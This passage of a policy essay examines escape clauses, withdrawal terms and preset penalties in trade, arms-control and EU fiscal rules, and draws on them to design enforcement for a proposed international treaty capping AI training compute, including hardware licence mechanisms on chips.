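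Strict enforcement also makes treaties harder to conclude. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that states bargain longer over terms they expect to last. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) argues that an escape clause makes bargaining easier, because a government that gets a poor deal can get relief later.

### What the way out should cost

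In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low, but in any year an industry may press one of them for protection harder than anyone expected. That government can keep the agreement, break it, or use the escape clause and bear a penalty. If it breaks the agreement, the other government stops cooperating for good. If it bears the penalty, the other tolerates the lapse, because it may want the same relief later. No one has to enforce the penalty, because a government that wants to keep its partner's cooperation will bear it voluntarily. The institution only has to confirm that the government has done so.

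Suppose two identical states agree on a limit. In ten typical years, exceeding it would be worth 2 to a state in each of seven quiet years, 8 in each of two hard years and 20 in one emergency year. Whenever one state exceeds the limit, the other loses 6. A state that breaks the treaty openly loses future benefits worth 12. A state that uses the escape clause pays its price to the other state as compensation. The last column compares the result with full compliance.

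| Price | When a state exceeds the limit | Average result per state per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every year | −1.0 |
| 6 | Hard years and emergencies | +1.8 |
| 10 | Emergencies only | +1.4 |
| 15 | It breaks the treaty in the first emergency | 0 until then, −1.0 afterwards |

At a price of 1, the clause leaves both states where they would be without a treaty. At 15, a state in an emergency gains 20 − 15 = 5 by paying and 20 − 12 = 8 by breaking the treaty, so it breaks the treaty. Since either state may have the emergency, this breach comes after about five years on average. A price of 6 works best because it equals the harm to the other state, so a state uses the clause only when it gains more than the other state loses.

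A high price can also keep states from joining. Suppose one of the two expects four emergencies and six quiet years over a decade, and the drafters have made the price impossible to avoid. At a price of 15, joining is worth 29 to that state over the ten years, including a net gain of 9 from the other state's one payment after subtracting the harm. Without a treaty it would get 4 × 20 + 6 × 2 − 10 × 6 = 32, so it refuses. At a price of 6, joining is worth 56. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, likewise call the cost of reneging a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments.

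Drafters cannot rely on governments to say honestly how badly they need relief. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, study agreements in which each government alone knows how much pressure it is under. Requiring a government to give something up in return for relief helps, because one that is exaggerating will be less willing to do so.

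In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann applied a similar idea to Rogoff's strict central banker by letting the government override the banker at a fixed loss to itself. After small shocks, overriding isn't worth that loss, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. After an extreme shock, the government would override, so the banker gives way just enough to prevent it, and the override goes unused. A treaty's technical body might behave in the same way, relaxing a limit before a party invokes the escape clause. It would give way most readily to governments that would lose least by invoking it.

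A fixed penalty for using an escape clause can also fail because of what people expect. Obstfeld (1991), *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, models a government that has promised a fixed exchange rate and faces a political penalty if it devalues. Its gain from devaluing grows with the square of φ + k + u, where φ is the devaluation that workers expect, k is a standing shortfall in employment and u is the current shock. Suppose k is 1 and devaluing becomes worthwhile when the sum passes 4. If nobody expects a devaluation, only a shock above 3 will cause one. If workers expect a devaluation of 2 and raise their wage demands to match, any shock above 1 is enough. The same penalty can therefore support a good rule or lead to an outcome far worse than a rule with no escape clause.

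An AI escape clause could fail if Beijing expected Washington to claim an emergency. Beijing would then prepare a large training run of its own, and Washington could cite those preparations as the emergency.

### Safeguards and the security exception

In trade law, governments have preferred the escape routes that burden them least. Article XIX of GATT let a government protect an industry that imports were seriously injuring, but the affected exporters could demand compensation or retaliate. Governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, according to Rosendorff and Milner. They more often imposed duties on goods that foreign firms were allegedly selling too cheaply, which they have done more than 2,000 times since 1970. They also pressed exporters to accept "voluntary" limits, like those on Japanese steel.

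The WTO's founders responded in 1994 by banning the voluntary limits and making the official clause easier to use. A government may now protect an industry for up to four years, or eight with an extension, and exporting countries generally cannot retaliate in the first three years. But the easier terms can also let a government protect an industry unlawfully. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared to retaliate, and Bush lifted them that December. American steelmakers had received about 20 months of unlawful protection, with almost no penalty for the government.

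The security exception in Article XXI of GATT lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security, for example in war or another international emergency. The government owes no compensation and faces no time limit. Governments used the exception sparingly for decades, partly because each feared that the others would copy it. In March 2018 the United States cited national security when it put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, which soon applied to imports from its allies as well. It argued that no WTO panel could review this judgement.

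A panel rejected that reading in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought over Russian limits on its transit trade. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, and found that one did. In December 2022 other panels found no such emergency behind the American tariffs, and the United States appealed to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear cases. By then several trading partners, including the EU and China, had retaliated without waiting for a ruling. They argued that the tariffs were really safeguards, and in effect took the compensation that the United States had avoided giving.

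Requiring governments to give something up when they use one escape clause achieves little if they can use another freely. If an AI agreement had such a requirement for its emergency clause but also an open-ended exception for national security, governments would in practice use only the exception, since they can describe almost any advanced model as a security matter.

### Leaving the treaty

Arms control treaties usually offer no temporary relief, only withdrawal. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. Many of these treaties copy one formula, which lets a party leave if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". The table draws mostly on the treaties surveyed by Finke and by Scher and colleagues.

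| Treaty | Notice | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Japan |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 3 months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Nobody |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | 6 months | United States |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 90 days | Nobody |
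| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 1 year, longer during a war | Nobody |

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA had demanded a special inspection. It suspended the notice that June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and won talks with the United States. In January 2003 it announced that the withdrawal would take effect the next day, treating the notice period as if it had only been paused. Many governments do not accept that it validly left, but the treaty has no procedure for settling the question. Even a valid withdrawal would have brought no penalty under the treaty itself, which does not require a departing state to give up the nuclear material and equipment it obtained as a member.

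The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of cheating. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States first publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and Russia denied it. With no council to rule on the charge, the United States gave notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August. On 18 August it tested a ground-launched missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. It had begun research on such missiles in 2017, which the treaty allowed, so the notice period delayed it very little.

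Drafters cannot rule out withdrawal just by omitting a withdrawal clause. Under the law of treaties, a party can still leave if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. In rare cases, a party can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI might count as such a change.

### What research on treaty design finds

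Barbara Koremenos, who has compared the terms of large samples of treaties, finds that states facing more uncertainty tend to choose agreements that expire, so that they can renegotiate. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, far fewer than the ratifications over the same period. Helfer argues that the right to leave helps states accept deeper commitments, and that notice periods limit the damage from a withdrawal by giving the remaining members time to adjust. Leslie Johns, a political scientist, argues that a more demanding treaty must also be more flexible to keep its members, because stricter rules improve compliance among those who stay but push others out.

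These claims fit the trade record, but the evidence is weaker for security treaties. Governments choose a treaty's depth and its exits together, so a correlation between them does not show that easier exits caused deeper commitments. Rosendorff and Milner leave the testing of their predictions to later research. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without a temporary escape clause, though they allowed withdrawal.

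### Emergency relief in an AI agreement

A government facing a new disease might want to train a medical model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft lets the technical body authorize larger runs for purposes such as medicine, but the United States or China could veto this. An escape clause would replace the approval with conditions and a price. The government could do one run, up to a fixed size, at a declared site with inspectors present.

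Trade safeguards are a poor guide to what a government should give up in return for using an escape clause, because a tariff ends when the government lifts it, whereas a model remains after the emergency. The terms of the clause should therefore remove the government's private advantage from the model. For example, a model trained to find a treatment for a disease could stay at the monitored site, where every party could use it for that purpose. A government that really needed the treatment would lose little under these terms.

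The government most likely to abuse an escape clause is one that has a leading AI developer and already wanted a larger model. If it cited a health emergency, its request would probably arrive within days, with the code and data already finished. The training data would cover far more than medicine, and the government would soon ask to move copies of the model elsewhere. Inspectors can check for all of these signs. They could not easily check whether a claimed military emergency was real, so the clause should list the emergencies that qualify and leave out "national security".

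### Revising the thresholds

Changing the limit for everyone can reduce the need for individual escapes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, described thresholds that would fall as algorithms improved. The question of when a limit may rise has received less attention. Finke proposes that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

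Supporters and opponents of a higher ceiling could both abuse the revision process. Companies that wanted a higher ceiling would work to satisfy the test for raising it, whether or not the danger had fallen. If the test were an absence of harmful incidents, Finke warns, someone who wanted to keep the existing ceiling could cause an incident. Warning signs would include a cluster of incidents just before a review and a government that blocks a lower ceiling while its companies are planning runs just beneath the existing one. The technical body should publish its test results before the vote, and a government that votes against its advice should have to say which result it disputes.

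### How much notice

The two proposals for notice periods differ because they protect different states. Finke recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and a co-author analysed. Finke based the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that a member can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that has started building. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

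To protect the states that stay, Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, along with its chip-making equipment. After leaving, the state could still face "protective actions", which can include sabotage or military strikes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents orderly withdrawal as one of several alternatives to military conflict.

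These terms deter a small state. A state with a million H100s, however, would have to give up chips worth about $31 billion at 2025 prices, along with most of its AI industry. It would more likely stop cooperating and keep the chips, just as the state in the example broke the treaty when relief cost 15. The terms also depend on the other members being able to force it to comply, which is doubtful for the United States or China.

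A more usable clause would let a departing state keep its chips but leave them under monitoring and the training limits until the last day of notice. A notice period of twelve months would match the time Gan's model gives a follower to catch up at the start of a pause. The other parties could use the year to build sites and prepare code, but should not exceed the limits until the departure takes effect. If they could restart as soon as they received notice, a state that wanted to leave would cheat secretly instead of giving notice.

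The state most likely to abuse an exit clause is one that has already broken the limits and wants to leave before inspectors report it, as Canada left Kyoto before it could be found in breach. It would give notice soon after a request for access. The notice period should therefore pause while a case is open, much as the nuclear prohibition treaty keeps a withdrawing member that is at war bound until the war ends. The case would need its own deadline, or a rival could use accusations to trap a state in the treaty. A state might also give notice repeatedly to win concessions, as North Korea did. Any state that withdraws its notice should therefore have to serve the full notice period if it gives notice again.

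### Whether the strong can always pay

One objection to escape clauses is that rich states can simply pay to exceed a limit. Rosendorff and Milner's result does not answer this objection, because they assume two identical countries. They do note that a country better able to absorb shocks would want a higher price for using the clause, because it would need relief less often. Raising a flat price could therefore help more resilient countries by making the clause too expensive for everyone else.

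One remedy is to scale the price to the size of the state. Suppose a large state gains ten times as much from exceeding the limit as the state in the example, or 20 in an ordinary year, 80 in a hard year and 200 in an emergency. At a flat price of 6 it would exceed the limit every year, but at 60 it would do so only in hard years and emergencies, like the small state. But the large state may also find it easier to leave. If the treaty's future benefits were worth only 50 to it, it would rather break the treaty than pay 60. Basing the price on the number of chips a state has would also give governments a reason to hide some.

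The other remedy is to limit how often a state may use the clause, a limit that no state can pay to avoid. The WTO does this in part by normally requiring a government that has protected a product to wait at least two years before protecting it again. Suppose each state may use the clause once in ten years and has a 10 per cent chance of an emergency each year. Over the ten years, it has a 26 per cent chance of two or more emergencies, and it would have no lawful relief in the second. It also has a 35 per cent chance of having none, in which case it will be tempted to use the clause on something minor before the ten years end.

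Limiting the number of emergency training runs suits AI better than charging a fee for them, because one unlawful model can do lasting harm however much its owner pays. Each party could have one emergency run every five years, with the same maximum size for all, and the resulting model would stay at the monitored site. A powerful state would still get more out of its run, because it has better engineers and data, but it could not buy a second one.

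## How preset penalties get undone

Drafters write escape clauses and exits on purpose, but governments have also found ways out of penalties that were supposed to leave none. Two sets of rules have a long enough record to show how. The first is the European Union's limit on budget deficits, where the EU made fines harder to block in 2011. The second is a pair of American nuclear sanctions laws, which are domestic statutes that Congress wrote much like automatic triggers in a treaty.

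### France and Germany in 2003

The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 governs how the EU enforces two limits, a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP and public debt of 60 per cent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses each country's budget and recommends the next step against a country that exceeds them. The Council, here made up of finance ministers, votes on the recommendation. They first declare a deficit excessive and set a deadline for correcting it, then decide whether the country has taken effective action. They can eventually fine the country if it uses the euro.

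In November 2003 the Commission asked ministers to find that France and Germany had done too little to cut their deficits and to give them formal notice, the last step before fines. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. Notice to France needed 40 of the 60 weighted votes held by the other euro members. Germany and Italy had ten each, so they could block it with any third country. The proposals failed on 25 November, and ministers instead passed a weaker text welcoming the two governments' promises to get their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*. They also suspended both procedures for as long as the governments kept those promises.

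The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled partly in its favor (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04*, 2004). The Court held that ministers had acted unlawfully by suspending the procedures on grounds that the rules did not list, and by changing their earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission. But if ministers fail to reach a majority, the procedure stops anyway and the Court has no decision to annul, so ministers could get the same result next time by voting no and adopting no text.

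The ruling did not restore the old deadline. *Commissie*, an announcement on a Dutch politics website, records that the Commission accepted a 2005 deadline because both governments had planned their budgets around the annulled text. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines.

### From the Council's vote to the Commission's proposal

During the euro debt crisis the EU reversed the default, so that a fine stands unless ministers reject it. *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives the Commission 20 days to recommend a fine of 0.2 per cent of a euro country's GDP once ministers find that the country has not taken effective action. Ministers then have ten days to reject the fine by qualified majority. In 2016, when 19 countries used the euro, a rejection would have required votes from ten of the other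 18, representing 65 per cent of their combined population.

This left two decisions with the Commission. Ministers cannot find that a country has failed to act until the Commission recommends that finding. The Commission may also recommend reducing or cancelling the fine because of exceptional economic circumstances or because the country has sent a "reasoned request", though the regulation does not define what counts as a good reason.

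The first test came on 12 July 2016, when ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action to correct their deficits, according to the Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2016). Six days later, Portugal asked for a fine of zero, citing its past reforms and its promise to correct the deficit that year. The Council found no exceptional circumstances that justified a reduction, according to its decision on Portugal on EUR-Lex, so any reduction had to rest on Portugal's request alone. The Commission recommended fines of zero for both countries, and ministers agreed on 8 August. Spain's fine would otherwise have been about €2 billion.

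The reversed default now protected Spain and Portugal, because a government that wanted a fine needed a qualified majority to amend the Commission's recommendation. Peter Kažimír, who chaired the ministers, said there was no appetite for that, according to Agence Europe's *Council cancels all financial penalties against Spain and Portugal*.

The Commission had reasons for leniency. Fines would have widened the deficits they were meant to punish, Portugal had recently come through a harsh rescue programme, and Spain was struggling to form a government. But the drafters of the rules could have foreseen the effect on deficits in 2011, since every country that reaches the point of being fined is short of money.

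France has never come as close to a fine, although its deficit has exceeded 3 per cent of GDP in most years since 2002. On the Commission's recommendation, ministers moved France's deadline for correcting the deficit from 2012 to 2013, then to 2015 and 2017. In May 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, said it had given France leeway "because it is France". The EU closed the case in 2018, opened another in 2024 and gave France until 2029.

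In June 2026 the Commission judged that France had taken effective action, according to the European Commission's *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026). Yet it expected French spending to grow by 1.4 per cent that year, above the agreed 1.2 per cent, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*. On 24 November it took no further step against France or Belgium, partly because neither had a budget for the next year and partly because of an allowance for defence spending, B.T.'s *Frankrig og Belgien undgår igen EU-krav trods store underskud og gæld* (2026) reported. If that account is right, a government can delay the Commission's judgement by not passing a budget.

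On the same day, the Commission recommended a finding against Bulgaria, which joined the euro in January. Ministers will decide on 11 December, according to BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* (2026), and Bulgaria could become the first country to pay a fine for an excessive deficit. Bulgaria's overrun is far larger than France's, so the different treatment is not clear evidence of favouritism towards France. Bulgaria's spending will grow by 10.7 per cent this year against a limit of 4.2 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* (2026).

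Germany avoided an EU deficit procedure through a clause that exempts extra defence spending of up to 1.5 per cent of GDP, as UNN's *The EU threatened Germany and France with sanctions over excessive budget deficits* (2026) reported. Nineteen members have activated the clause, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU warns 11 states on spending rules, seeks escalation for Bulgaria, Hungary* (2026), so it isn't limited to powerful states.

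The Commission now holds most of the discretion that ministers used openly in 2003, through its choice of what to recommend. Commissioners must act independently of governments, which makes the Commission less partisan than a council. But governments nominate its president, who may want their support for a second term.

### India and Pakistan

The two American laws worked in opposite directions. Under the 1994 version of the Glenn Amendment, the president had to impose sanctions after determining that a state outside the five recognized nuclear powers had exploded a nuclear device. The law required him to end most aid, arms sales and government credit, oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank, and bar American banks from lending to the offending government except for food. He could delay the sanctions for 30 days but had no lasting power to waive them.

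India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998 and announced the tests itself, so the facts were not in dispute. President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan saw India sanctioned and still tested on 28 May, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on it two days later.

The trigger had worked, but the sanctions also threatened American wheat farmers' sales to Pakistan, so by mid-July Congress had exempted credit for food exports. In October it let the president waive most of the economic sanctions for a year. Clinton used this power in early November, less than six months after India's first test. He also eased American opposition to international loans for Pakistan, which was close to default. Congress made the waiver power permanent in 1999, and President George W. Bush lifted the remaining sanctions in September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

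The Pressler Amendment of 1985, which applied only to Pakistan, barred American aid and arms sales unless the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would reduce the risk of its getting one. If the president did nothing, the aid and sales would stop.

Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certificate every year until 1990. Pakistan was then the main route for American support to Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. The wording made signing easier, because the test was whether Pakistan possessed a device, and a country can come very close to building a device without possessing one. In 1984 a Senate committee had adopted a stricter test, which also covered developing a device, but then replaced it with Senator Pressler's.

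In October 1990 Bush did not sign the certificate, and aid stopped. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan in February 1989, which suggests that presidents kept signing for as long as Pakistan was useful. But Bush had signed once more after the withdrawal, and American officials had reportedly concluded in 1990 that Pakistan's programme had gone further, so his decision may have reflected new evidence as well as changed politics. The United States also withheld F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had paid for. In the mid-1990s Congress relaxed the law and released other military equipment.

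### Six routes

A preset penalty can fail at the finding, at the sanction itself, or when governments have to carry it out.

| Route | Example | Warning sign | Drafting answer | What the answer costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | France, 2026 | Cases stay open past their dates | Silence at the deadline counts as a finding | Slow inspectors condemn complying states |
| Narrow finding | Pakistan before 1990 | The report answers the exact legal question and omits known facts | Published reasons and evidence | Exposes intelligence sources and company secrets |
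| Waiver | India and Pakistan, 1998 | Exporters ask for exemptions | Waivers expire unless the enforcers renew them with reasons | Recurring disputes, and less to offer a state that cooperates |
| Penalty of zero | Spain and Portugal, 2016 | The offender offers promises but no new facts | A minimum penalty | Enforcers may avoid the finding instead |
| Change of rule | The looser deficit rules of 2005 | Governments with open cases propose reforms | No amendment applies to an open case | A bad rule stays in force for that case |
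| Non-implementation | UN sanctions on Iran since 2025 | Governments issue no national regulations | A penalty the treaty body carries out itself | Parties must hand over assets or control in advance |

Treating a missed deadline as a finding of breach is the harshest of these answers. If inspectors opened 40 cases a year and closed 90 per cent of them on time, four cases a year would end in a finding of breach by default, whatever the states involved had done. A rival of the state under investigation might also obstruct the inspectors so that the deadline passes. The clock should therefore stop when the inspectors are at fault for the delay, and somebody outside the inspectorate would have to judge who is at fault.

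A deadline also doesn't ensure an honest answer. Under the Pressler Amendment, the penalty already applied unless the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and presidents avoided it by signing the certificate. A requirement to publish reasons would have made this harder, since presidents would have had to state how close Pakistan was to having one. Part of the evidence could stay secret if a few experts with security clearances, drawn from several countries, could read it.

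A minimum penalty shifts political pressure to the earlier decision on whether a state has broken the rules. If the 2011 regulation had set a minimum fine of €1 billion, the Commission might never have recommended the July 2016 finding against Spain. The EU has since cut the fines instead. According to Antena 3's *Premieră în Uniunea Europeană*, the economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, said massive fines had made the rules too unattractive to enforce.

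Bulgaria's fine could be up to 0.02 per cent of GDP, a tenth of the old rate, or about €25 million. An earlier BTA report, *EC to Propose Opening Excessive Deficit Procedure for Bulgaria, Commissioner Dombrovskis Says*, put the ceiling at 0.05 per cent every six months. The smaller fine may explain why the Commission was willing to act. But Bulgaria's spending has overshot its path by 2.3 per cent of GDP, 115 times the maximum fine, so the fine alone would not be a deterrent.

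A bar on amending the rules mid-case would have stopped ministers from easing the deficit rules while the cases against France and Germany were still open. Such a bar must still let a state correct its data, as Zambia did under the Montreal Protocol. The parties can override the bar if they all agree, and a national legislature can't bind itself at all, so Congress needed only an ordinary act to undo its own sanctions.

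The best protection against governments failing to impose a penalty is to choose one that no government has to carry out, such as forfeiting a deposit, but the strongest states are the least likely to pay a deposit.

### Whether binding rules are worth having

These cases can be read as showing that binding rules are useless against important states. No EU country has yet paid a fine for an excessive deficit, though the Pact dates from 1997. The Glenn Amendment did not stop India or Pakistan from testing, and most of its economic sanctions were gone within six months. The Pressler Amendment did not stop aid to Pakistan while Washington needed its help. On this reading, governments made the decisions they would have made anyway, with more paperwork, and Juncker suffered no consequences for saying openly why France got leeway.

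The other reading is that rules make favouritism harder, though not always hard enough to prevent it. In 2003 ministers had to overrule the Commission in public, and a court then found that they had broken the law. In 2016 the Commission had to cancel a fine in writing, after ministers had already declared the breach. Clinton needed an act of Congress to relieve India and Pakistan of sanctions. In 1990 Bush had only to leave a certificate unsigned for the Pressler Amendment to cut off a long-standing partner, a step he would otherwise have had to choose to take.

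Governments also seem to worry about the prospect of a finding against them even when the fine is small. Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, calls the proposed fine financially "symbolic" but complains that it harms the country's reputation and that the opposition is eager to use it, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026).

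The second reading fits the evidence better, though not completely. In the earlier waiver model, a rule works only if sparing a friend is worse for the enforcers than punishing it. Sparing an offender did burden the enforcers in all these cases, but not enough to protect the rule when the offender was France or a wartime partner. The record also overstates failure, because nobody can count the governments that trimmed their budgets early to avoid a procedure.

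Ministers did approve two fines under the 2011 regulation, which allows fines of up to 0.2 per cent of GDP for misreporting deficit or debt figures. Spain was fined nearly €19 million in 2015, after a Commission investigation listed in Parltrack's *Economic governance*, and Austria was fined almost €27 million in 2018. Both cases concerned a regional government's false accounts, which auditors could check against the books. These fines do not take effect by default, so ministers had to vote for them. The clear findings and modest sums probably mattered more to the outcome than the voting rule.

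## Drafting an enforcement clause for an AI agreement

The two fines that EU ministers approved were small and followed findings that auditors could check. An AI agreement would have to restrain much stronger states with much more to gain from breaking it. Existing proposals differ widely in how much of the response to a breach they fix in advance.

### What the proposals do after a breach

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to automatic enforcement in its rule that owners must switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors need not prove that anyone exceeded a limit, so a state gains nothing by making its chips hard to inspect.

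The two strongest states, the United States and China, could escape this rule because, as the Executive Council's first members, each may veto any decision of the treaty's technical body. The United States alone could cancel an order to shut down an American data centre or to pause a dangerous training run. Japan or Brazil would have to obey such an order, or persuade one of the two powers to veto it.

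The draft would have the Council decide on suspected breaches within hours or days, far faster than the IAEA Board. But any decision to act needs consensus, so the United States and China could each end a case against itself by voting no, whereas an accused state on the IAEA Board would need allies to do so.

Parties may then take "protective actions", which would normally start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the offender's AI development. The Council could never approve such action against one of its two founding members, so the other would have to act on its own judgement. Scher and colleagues intend this because they want the two powers to verify and enforce compliance in parallel while giving up as little autonomy as possible. The agreement would give these two states better evidence of each other's breaches, but each would still decide for itself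 how to respond, as it does today.

Consensus also affects the inspectors. The Council appoints the head of the technical body for four years, may renew the term once, and adopts the budget. Neither government alone can dismiss the head, which gives the head some protection. But either can refuse a second term or hold up the budget, so a head who reports a breach by one of them can expect to leave after four years.

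Article X of *If Anyone Builds It*, another version of the draft, would let a majority of the Council approve a challenge inspection. A majority of a two-member council is both members, so this would help only if the Council grew. The host state would have 24 hours to open the site, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it during that time. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, who would come from lists prepared beforehand. Article X also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country. This would prevent a rival from using them as harassment, but a country the size of China or the United States could easily have more than 20 suspicious buildings.

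AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country's auditors would work in the other's data centres, and other auditors would track new chips from the factory. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a post by a member of the team, the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at audited sites. If China had the equivalent of 3 million H100s, the other 1.5 per cent would be equivalent to 45,000 H100s, which together could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about six hours.

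Plan A relies on transparency and on the threat that each side could destroy the other's computing capacity. The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal contains no procedures for making decisions. In the discussion of that review, one of the plan's authors accepts that governments would have to "muddle through" case by case, but argues that this would still be a significant improvement on the status quo. The threat of destruction may deter a full breakout, but it is too severe for a training run 5 per cent over a limit or a few hundred missing chips, and a government would have no agreed response to either.

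The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* moves the discretion to a network of safety institutes, while *Treaty-Following AI* moves it to whoever interprets the treaty.

| Proposal | What follows a suspected breach | Grade | Could the accused power block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, unverifiable chips | Owners switch them off | Goes ahead unless stopped | Yes, by veto |
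| Scher and colleagues, other breaches | The Council decides, and parties may act | Free vote | Yes, in the Council |
| Conditional treaty | Safety institutes may order a pause | Free decision by experts | Depends on how the institutes decide |
| Plan A | Each government chooses its response | No common decision | No, but its rival may hold back |
| Treaty-following AI | The agent refuses the order | Carries itself out | Only by controlling the interpretation |

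### Enforcement built into chips

A chip could also carry out the penalty itself. *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small extra processor that would sit with each AI chip in a secure casing. The processor could give other governments verifiable information about what the chip had done and limit what the chip does next.

The processor could enforce a treaty in two ways. It could store rules the parties had agreed on and block any computation that broke them, such as a training run above the ceiling. Or it could let the chip work only while it had a valid licence, which somebody would have to renew at fixed intervals.

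Both methods remove the vote at the moment of breach. Governments would still vote on the rules and on who may renew licences, but before knowing whose data centre would be affected. An ally that wanted to help an offender would have to change a general rule, and the change would apply to the ally's rivals too.

With licences, the result depends mostly on who holds the renewal keys. The table assumes that the accused state holds one. In the five-key case, the United States, China and three other countries hold one key each.

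| Keys needed to renew | Refusals that stop the accused state's chips | Friends it needs to keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| Either of 2 | 2, including its own | None |
| Both of 2 | 1 | 1, its rival |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 3 |

If either power's key is enough to renew a licence, each power can renew its own and the system restrains nobody. If both keys are needed, each power can shut down the other without breaching the agreement. Requiring three of five keys is the most balanced of these rules, because neither power could shut down the other alone, and an offender would need two other key holders to renew its licences. An ally's delay helps the accused in a council, but here it would bring the shutdown closer, because licences lapse unless they are renewed.

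The drafters also have to choose how long a licence lasts. A short licence lets key holders respond quickly but gives more occasions for a renewal to fail by accident. Suppose that each renewal has a 1 per cent chance of failing for an innocent reason, such as a procedural dispute or a technical fault:

| Licence length | Average wait before a refusal takes effect | Chance of an accidental lapse in a year |
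|---|---|---|
| One week | 3.5 days | 41% |
| One month | 15 days | 11% |
| Three months | 45 days | 4% |

If a chip's licence lapsed by accident, a hospital's or bank's AI service could stop along with the training runs that the treaty covers. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline set of rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, for chips to fall back on. For example, a chip without a valid licence might keep running existing models but not train new ones. This would make accidental lapses and malicious refusals much less harmful while still stopping the activity that the ceiling limits.

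Distrust is harder to deal with. American and Chinese officials would each suspect a processor designed in the other's country. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that governments could design the processor together and justify every choice to one another.

If that proved impossible, every operation could pass through two processors, one from each bloc, and the chip would lock whenever their outputs differed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this might raise the added expense from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. But a fault in either processor would lock the chip, so wrongful shutdowns would be more common. Aarne and Petrie consider it unworkable for one bloc alone to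 design the processor for the other's chips, since it could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

The factories would also need supervision. Representatives of each bloc would be present, and the parties would test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one device from a faulty batch of 1,000, and a 99 per cent chance with a batch of 5,000.

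Even a trusted device would leave some political discretion. Governments would still need inspectors for chips made without one. Aarne and Petrie also assume that retaliation would deter states from tampering with the devices, but governments would have to decide on that retaliation after the tampering happened. Hardware could therefore make ordinary breaches very difficult, but the same councils and rival governments would still decide how to respond to the gravest breach.

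### An illustrative clause

An enforcement clause can combine a breach defined by something countable, a quick technical check, a freeze that inspectors can reverse, and a penalty that takes effect unless the council votes to block it. The text below assumes the 21-member council described earlier, with seven members aligned with Washington, seven with Beijing and seven with neither. Each member declares its group when it joins.

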